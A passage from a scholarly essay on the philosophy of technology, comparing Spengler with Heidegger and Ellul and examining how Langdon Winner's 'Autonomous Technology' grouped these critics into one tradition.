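Swer regrets that Rockmore did not develop the list, and several items do not fit the lecture of 1953. Heidegger took up the concept of the instrument to get beyond it. "Care" is a term from *Being and Time*, where it describes human existence in general. Heidegger did not exactly condemn technology either, since he thought cursing it as the devil's work was as futile as submitting to it blindly. The link with culture and the sense of a turning point do fit, but they also fit Jünger and many other writers of the Weimar years.

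Heidegger's later work contains a "history of Being", a sequence of epochs in which things in general appear to people in different ways. Michael Zimmerman suggested in 1990 that Heidegger developed it to supply the genuine philosophy of history he had failed to find in Spengler. This would make Spengler important as an opponent, and Heidegger's complaints in the 1920s support the idea.

Johnson goes further, arguing that Heidegger reworked Spengler's own word, *Untergang*, in unpublished writings of the late 1930s and early 1940s. Spengler used it to mean the end of the West, while Heidegger used it to mean that the truth of Being had sunk out of sight since the Greeks, a loss that might prepare another beginning. The argument is plausible, but Heidegger could have found a hopeful sense of *Untergang* in Nietzsche instead of by reversing Spengler's meaning, since *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*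 had already used the word for a going-under that is also a crossing to something else.

In a 2003 book on Heidegger and historical meaning, Jeffrey Barash concluded that most of the similarities between Spengler and the early Heidegger are more apparent than real. This is consistent with Heidegger's lectures of the 1920s, in which he rejected the idea of predicting a culture's future from its past. But Barash's conclusion covers only the early work, and leaves open how close Heidegger came to Spengler after he turned to technology.

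Swer makes the most detailed case for a similarity in the later work. He argues that both men took an unusual path from mathematics through science to technology. Both thought of mathematics as a decision, made before experience, about what can count as a thing. In their view, modern science carries out that decision and technology completes it. Swer also finds a gap between Heidegger's earlier writings on science, which stop at the object that faces an observing subject, and his 1953 account of standing-reserve, in which even objects have disappeared. Spengler had described the missing step in 1918, when he wrote that Western science dissolves visible things into functions.

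Heidegger could have found that step elsewhere. Cassirer had traced the shift from things to functions in *Substance and Function* in 1910, and Heidegger cited the physicist Werner Heisenberg on the disappearance of the object from atomic physics. Swer asks only that scholars reconsider the possibility of a "non-trivial" influence. He confines the comparison to the first volume of *The Decline* and sets *Man and Technics* aside, because he thinks its view of man as a beast of prey and of history as a single line belongs to a different philosophy. If he is right, the strongest parallel with Heidegger is in *The Decline* rather than in *Man and Technics*, the book that commentators often name as Heidegger's forerunner.

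Shared sources would explain part of the resemblance between Spengler and Heidegger. Swer reports David Cooper's argument that Spengler took his metaphysics of the will to power from Nietzsche and his historical view of life from Wilhelm Dilthey, who held that people understand themselves only through their history. Heidegger studied both closely. He credited Dilthey with understanding the aim of Heidegger's own philosophical method before it had a name, and he lectured on Nietzsche for years from 1936. These sources account for the talk of epochs and power, but not for the use of the will to power to explain machines. Swer calls that step unprecedented, but concedes in a note that Jünger had taken it too.

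Jünger could therefore have passed Spengler's ideas to Heidegger. In a passage reprinted as *Jünger e a Gestalt do Trabalhador*, Zimmerman writes that Jünger influenced Heidegger's conception of modern technology more than anyone else did. He also compares Jünger's *Gestalt* of the worker, which drives people to mobilise the earth, with Heidegger's *Gestell*. Turnbull's *Heidegger and Junger on the significance of the century* quotes Zimmerman's phrase that Heidegger "used Jünger against Jünger" and notes that scholars still dispute the exact relationship between the two.

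Jünger's influence on Heidegger is thus well established, but Spengler's influence on Jünger is not. Swer asserts that the early Spengler influenced Jünger "massively", yet neither Jünger's later note on Spengler nor Spengler's letter about *The Worker* documents any such influence.

### An activity or a way of revealing, an end or a turn

Spengler and Heidegger agreed that technology is not a collection of tools. Spengler defined it as the tactics of living beings, from the lion to the diplomat. This extends the anthropological definition to animals but keeps its form, since a living thing still acts for a purpose. Heidegger would have called Spengler's definition correct and asked how the world comes to appear as prey or as fuel. He had also denied that animals and human beings form a single series, arguing in his 1929–30 lecture course that an animal is "poor in world" because it is absorbed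 in its surroundings and never encounters things as things. If he was right, a theory based on how animals hunt cannot explain modern technology such as power plants.

Spengler's account has the advantage of naming somebody who acts, whereas Heidegger attributed enframing to the history of Being, which nobody can question or hold to account. Herf, whom Mickevičius quotes, objected that Heidegger preferred speculating about the essence of technology to examining the social setting in which inventions arise. This objection also applies to Spengler, and it is close to Adorno's charge that Spengler mistook the rule of some people over others for destiny.

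Both men also thought that nobody can steer technology. Heidegger wrote that no individual, no commission of statesmen or scientists and no conference of industrial leaders could brake or direct the course of the atomic age, but he did not conclude that there was no way out. Spengler had written of the *Schicksal*, or fate, of machine technology. Heidegger rejected that word, which implies an unalterable course, and used *Geschick*, which translators render as "destining". He meant that people do not choose the way of revealing that comes to them, but remain free to consider it and so to relate differently to technology. In *The Turning*, Heidegger (1977) added that enframing can give way only to another destining, which nobody can predict from the course of history, whereas Spengler had built his whole method on such predictions.

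Heidegger's hope was so vague that almost anything could seem to fulfil it. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and Johnson quotes the notebooks to show that Heidegger believed National Socialism could begin a new phase of history, a belief he later gave up.

Swer raises a different difficulty. Spengler could cite dead cultures as evidence that one ends and another begins elsewhere. Heidegger extended the present epoch back to the early Greeks, so he had no earlier one to show how such epochs end. He might have answered that an unpredictable turn needs no precedent, but then only Hölderlin's lines would support his expectation of one.

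Swer also argues that if the mathematical view of nature belongs only to this epoch, modern technology cannot survive into the next. Heidegger recommended a calmer use of technical devices, saying yes and no to them at once, but this was advice for living in the present epoch. He did not explain how the machines could outlast it. On Swer's reading, Heidegger was as sure as Spengler that they would disappear but, unlike Spengler, thought the West might begin again without them.

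## Ellul and the critics after him, 1954 to the present

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) taught law and institutions at the University of Bordeaux and wrote Protestant theology. He published his main book on technology in 1954, a year after Heidegger's lecture. Like Heidegger, he thought nobody controlled technology. Heidegger had attributed this to a way of revealing that nobody chose, while Ellul attributed it to the more ordinary practice of seeking the most efficient method in every activity.

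### Technique and its characteristics

In *The Technological Society* (French 1954, English 1964), Ellul defined technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field, at a given stage of development. Machines are only one part of technique. *Technique and Control* (Elwell 2026), a study of Ellul's sociology, discusses technique in counselling, parenting, sport and leisure.

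Ellul distinguished technical operations from what he called the technical phenomenon. A technical operation is any work that follows a method, such as chipping a flint, and people have always done such work. The technical phenomenon appears when people consciously compare methods and calculate which is best. Spengler's term "technics", by which he meant the tactics of all life, covers the operations, but he had no separate word for the calculation.

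The distinction let Ellul ask why technique had grown so quickly since about 1750. He named five conditions: a long store of technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society loose enough to reorganise, and a clear intention to use technique everywhere. Historians can check whether these conditions were present, but they can't check Spengler's explanation of a Faustian soul that longs for the infinite.

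Ellul listed six characteristics of modern technique, beginning with the automatic choice of methods. He argued that once somebody has measured two methods and found one more efficient, there is nothing left to decide. When surgeons become able to perform a previously impossible operation, they perform it, and Ellul denied that anyone really chooses this. The argument works best where everybody wants the same result. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) pointed out that "rational" may mean orderly, suited to an end or economical with resources, and that an institution can be rational in one sense and irrational in the others. People therefore have to decide what to measure, and they cannot settle that by calculation.

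Ellul used the term "self-augmentation" to mean that technique grows almost without decisive human intervention. Thousands of people add small improvements, and each new technique makes others possible. He held that this growth is irreversible within a given civilisation and tends to be geometric, because every technique can combine with many others.

Ellul's history of textile machinery shows how one invention leads to the next. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, so Edmund Cartwright built a power loom to use the surplus. Spengler had made the same point, that every invention makes further ones necessary, by tracing a chain from draught animals to roads.

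Ellul's version is easier to test because he names the machines and puts them in order, but he leaves out why people with money thought they were worth buying. The shuttle explains why a better spinning machine would have been useful. Yet a shortage of yarn is a problem only for somebody who wants to sell more cloth, and the manufacturers who paid for these machines had markets to supply and wages to cut.

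Ellul used the same history to illustrate how techniques become linked. Large machines require factories, factories require capital and transport, and workers who crowd into cities need housing, policing and entertainment. Each need requires its own technique, so engineering soon involves banking and administration.

Ellul used the term monism for his claim that all these techniques form a single whole, from which nobody can keep the good parts and discard the bad. His example was the police. The surest way to catch criminals is to supervise everybody, so a force that becomes better at protecting citizens also becomes better at watching them. In a passage reproduced in *Jacques Ellul Christian Anarchist* (2014), he argued that the whole structure of society required the perfection of police power, and denied that it came from the state's Machiavellianism.

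Ellul used "universalism" to mean that technique spreads to every country and every activity. Winner quotes his remark that technique had always been one element among many in a civilisation, but that "today technique has taken over the whole of civilization".

Autonomy, the last characteristic, means that technique follows its own rules whatever economists, politicians or moralists want. Ellul thought that even the moral conversion of the technicians would change nothing, because at best "they would cease to be good technicians". Spengler had supposed that machine industry would stop if its most gifted people deserted it, but in Ellul's account other technicians would replace them. Ellul's argument is stronger, since industry replaces individual engineers all the time, but the argument would fail if nearly everyone converted at once.

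Winner called Ellul the most notorious of the reductionists. Ellul treated even planning and public opinion, which might seem able to restrain technique, as products of it, and Winner concluded that no counterexample could refute him. Winner still valued *The Technological Society* as a book that readers "refute in dozens of ways, and then lose sleep over".

### Where Ellul departs from Spengler

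Ellul shared the first four of Spengler's six claims, including the claim that nobody directs technology. He rejected the fifth, that machine technology belongs to one civilisation and will die with it.

Ellul thought that technique had first developed mainly in the Near East, where people applied it to practical tasks with little scientific theory. He rejected the Western belief that the Oriental mind is mystical and has no interest in concrete action, an error Spengler had made when he wrote that non-white peoples had no inner need for machines. On Ellul's account, Japan's success with industry needs no special explanation, because an efficient method works for whoever adopts it. He therefore had no reason to expect machines to go out of use when the West declined.

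Ellul's technique also has no built-in purpose or predetermined end. Spengler had held that machine technology served the Faustian wish to command nature and was destined to die. Ellul wrote that technique "pursues no end, professed or unprofessed". People keep improving their means, and each improvement becomes a reason for the next.

The two men also disagreed about human nature. Spengler thought man was a beast of prey and would remain one. In Winner's reading, Ellul thought people could be changed almost without limit, and feared technique for that reason. One of Ellul's examples was economic man, the simple producer and consumer whom liberal economists had invented for their theories. Ellul argued that the pressure of economic life was turning real people into economic man just as economists were beginning to notice how complex people are. Winner saw in this a theologian's regret that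 God's creation was being replaced by much poorer designs.

Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. In his foreword to the American edition, he wrote that his forecast could prove wrong if a general war destroyed the technological society, if God intervened, or if enough people understood the threat and decided to assert their freedom. In Christianity Today's *Jacques Ellul* (1984), he said that he had tried to state the facts as realistically as possible, but that hope was central to his work.

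This hope is hard to reconcile with the book's argument, because if technique absorbs public opinion, it is difficult to see how a movement against it could start. Ellul could reply that he was describing how society behaves as long as nobody resists, which leaves individuals free to begin. That makes him a milder technological pessimist than Spengler, who thought people could not redirect technology at all, while Ellul thought they barely could.

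### What Ellul and Charbonneau read

None of these similarities shows that Ellul had read Spengler. The index of *The Technological Society* in English lists Spengler once, at page v, in the foreword by the American sociologist Robert Merton. Writing ten years after the French edition, Merton said that Ellul's book made Spengler's *Man and Technics* look "faded and unperceptive". An index can omit a name that appears in a note or a bibliography, but this one makes it unlikely that Ellul discussed Spengler in the main text.

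The dates of the French translations support the same conclusion. Gallimard published *Man and Technics* as *L'Homme et la technique* (1958), four years after Ellul's book. The library record lists that printing as the fifth edition, so an earlier one is possible, though French publishers often numbered batches of a single printing as editions. *The Decline of the West* was easier to find. The copyright page of a later reissue, *Le déclin de l'Occident* (2021), dates the translation to 1948. Ellul could also have used the German or English editions of either book.

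Ellul named the writers who influenced him. He grew up poor among the dockers of Bordeaux and read Marx's *Capital* by chance at nineteen. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in *The New Atlantis*, quotes him as saying that *Capital* explained "why my father was out of work". He became a Christian at about twenty-two and decided he could not be a Marxist in philosophy, but he said in a statement that Winner reprints that he had kept Marx's way of seeing economic and social problems. He told *Christianity Today* that he began reading Kierkegaard in about 1933, and later read Calvin, whom he found impossible, and the Swiss theologian Karl Barth.

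Ellul credited his friend Bernard Charbonneau, a geography teacher, with the idea that technique is the decisive force in modern society. He recalled in *Perspectives on Our Age* that Charbonneau had reached this view in 1934. The two had noticed that countries with different economies and laws shared a need to expand industry whatever the consequences, and they felt that Marx had not given technique its proper place. *Ecological Personalism* describes Charbonneau as Ellul's mentor in social thought and argues that Ellul's main ideas took shape in the French personalist movement of the 1930s, which attracted young people dissatisfied with the existing political camps.

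In January 1936, Charbonneau gave a public lecture in Bordeaux titled "Le Progrès contre l'Homme" ("Progress against Man"). Roy (2024) explains in *Charbonneau's Science vs Ellul's Technique* that Charbonneau usually wrote of "science" where Ellul wrote of "technique". Charbonneau attacked the defence that science is neutral and does harm only when outsiders misuse it. Ellul rejected the same defence of technique, arguing that nobody can separate its good uses from the bad. Besides this similarity of argument, Ellul's own testimony links the two men.

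Charbonneau might have passed on some of Spengler's ideas to Ellul, since the *Decline* was famous across Europe by 1934. But no letter, citation or reading note supports this, and the problem the two friends described came from Marx. They also had little help from French philosophy. *French Perspectives* finds almost nothing on technology in Sartre, Merleau-Ponty or Camus, although all three wrote when Heidegger was already influential in France.

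The evidence is better for the philosopher Gotthard Günther, who recalled in *Maschine, Seele und Weltgeschichte* ("Machine, Soul and World History") that he found *The Decline* on his father's desk at the end of 1918, when he was still at school. He finished the first volume within weeks and waited impatiently for the second. This recollection makes it reasonable to look for Spengler's influence in Günther's thinking about machines. Ellul left a comparable account of reading Marx.

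### How Winner assembled a tradition

Winner's *Autonomous Technology* placed Spengler and Ellul in the same tradition. Winner had studied at Berkeley during the protests of the 1960s, and in his preface he recalled a speaker on the steps of Sproul Hall who urged students to put their bodies on the gears of the machine. Winner wanted to know why so many writers thought technology had escaped control, and whether they were right.

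Winner first discussed Spengler in a chapter on technocracy, or rule by technical experts, after Francis Bacon, Saint-Simon, H. G. Wells and Thorstein Veblen. He read those four as arguing that only the technically trained can govern an advanced society. He quoted *The Decline* on the "quiet engineer" who is "the machine's master and destiny", and *Man and Technics* on people born to command and people born to obey. He added that Spengler, unlike the others, expected this rule to come at the end of a dying culture, which made his call to the engineer "a dirge sung very loudly". In a note, Winner described these ideas as mixed with unashamed racism.

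This reading overstates what Spengler claimed for engineers. He thought industry depended on them, but his forecast of Caesarism includes no period in which engineers rule. The passage about commanding and obeying comes from his account of early human organisation and applies to generals and master builders as much as to engineers. Winner also wrote that Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, had responded to Spengler's appeal, but gave no evidence that Speer took anything from Spengler.

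Winner then argued that the search for a ruling class of technicians had failed. Political scientists had looked for a group with a common background, a shared ideology and a desire for general power, but found specialists who mostly wanted to be left to their work. Engineers ignored Technocracy Inc., an American movement that sent caravans of grey cars across the country to promote government by engineers.

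Winner therefore asked what governs rather than who governs. Perhaps technical systems impose requirements that everyone has to meet, whoever holds office. Here he named *Man and Technics* a second time, at the head of a list of books that describe a self-maintaining technological society. The others are Friedrich Georg Jünger's *The Failure of Technology*, Karl Jaspers's *Man in the Modern Age*, Mumford's *The Myth of the Machine*, Herbert Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man*, Siegfried Giedion's *Mechanization Takes Command* and Ellul's *The Technological Society*.

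Spengler fits this list much better than the one with Saint-Simon and Veblen, because he thought the machine compelled employers and workers alike. But Winner had now listed Spengler under two views that Winner himself contrasted, rule by experts and an order in which nobody really rules.

The books on the list resemble Spengler's in different ways. Jünger (1898–1977), a poet and the younger brother of Ernst Jünger, published his in German in 1946. A subtitle in Marchioni's (2017) *Friedrich Georg Jünger, Die Perfektion der Technik* gives its theme as the enslavement and destruction of man by technology. Like Spengler, Jünger argued that machines do not reduce the total amount of work, and Winner used this argument against what he called the myth of labour-saving technology. Giedion, a Swiss historian of architecture, wrote that man is "overpowered by means" and pointed out that an elevator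 strike could paralyse the whole life of New York.

Mumford had changed his mind considerably since 1934. In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970) he argued that the first machine was made up of people, the thousands of labourers whom the kings of Egypt organised to build the pyramids. He called this the megamachine, and thought that modern science and the modern state had revived it. Spengler had also described how people organised to work together moved enormous stones and lost their freedom. But Mumford still believed there was a way out, and hoped that something like a spontaneous religious conversion would replace the mechanical picture of the world.

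Marcuse (1898–1979), like Adorno a member of the Frankfurt School, explained why opposition had become so weak. He argued in 1964 that advanced industrial society supplies goods and security in exchange for obedience, so it rarely needs terror. Workers who share in its comforts no longer want to overthrow it, and society absorbs the protests of bohemians and mystics as entertainment. Marcuse agreed with Ellul about how the system keeps control, though he still hoped for liberation. In a passage that Winner quotes, Ellul dismissed combinations of Freud and Marx, such as Marcuse's, as "haphazard verbiage".

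Winner did not claim that these authors had learned from Spengler, and he declined to trace "intellectual pedigrees". He did say that Jünger, Heidegger and Jaspers were clearly influenced by earlier German critics of the Enlightenment such as Hölderlin, which would explain part of what they share with Spengler.

Some links are still easy to establish. Mumford listed *Man and Technics* in the bibliography of his 1934 book and dismissed it as mysticism. Jaspers knew of Spengler by 1920, when Heidegger wrote to him about lecturing on *The Decline*. But Jaspers finished *Man in the Modern Age* in 1930, before *Man and Technics* appeared, so he cannot have drawn on the latter. Winner's only evidence for a link to Giedion, Marcuse and Ellul was their similarity to Spengler.

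Winner's own theory differs from Spengler's on what to do about technology. He described a process of "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the technical systems they built to serve those goals. An aerospace company with idle engineers looks for a mission that will employ them, and a large firm advertises to create demand for what it already makes. Spengler also claimed that the makers serve the machine, but Winner supported the claim with procedures that an investigator can examine and a legislature might forbid. He concluded that modern technology is badly made, not merely misused, and wanted citizens to debate its design before anyone builds it. He also proposed taking some systems out of use for a time to find out what people really need from them. These proposals make sense only if the development of technology is not destined.

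### Recent uses of Spengler

Arktos, a publisher associated with the European New Right, reissued *Man and Technics* in English in 2015. Its introduction credits Spengler with a sensitivity to fine distinctions and suggests that, in the grip of technology, "we are all children of Sisyphus". A new French translation, *L'homme et la technique* (2016), has a preface by the popular philosopher Michel Onfray and a presentation by the Germanist Gilbert Merlio.

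Scholars have since done some of the work that Winner left to others, mainly on the German writers. In 2025 Grande Sánchez used the *Black Notebooks* to do this work for Spengler and Heidegger. Scholars of Ellul have studied other subjects. Roy examines Ellul's debt to Charbonneau, and Elwell sets out Ellul's sociology.
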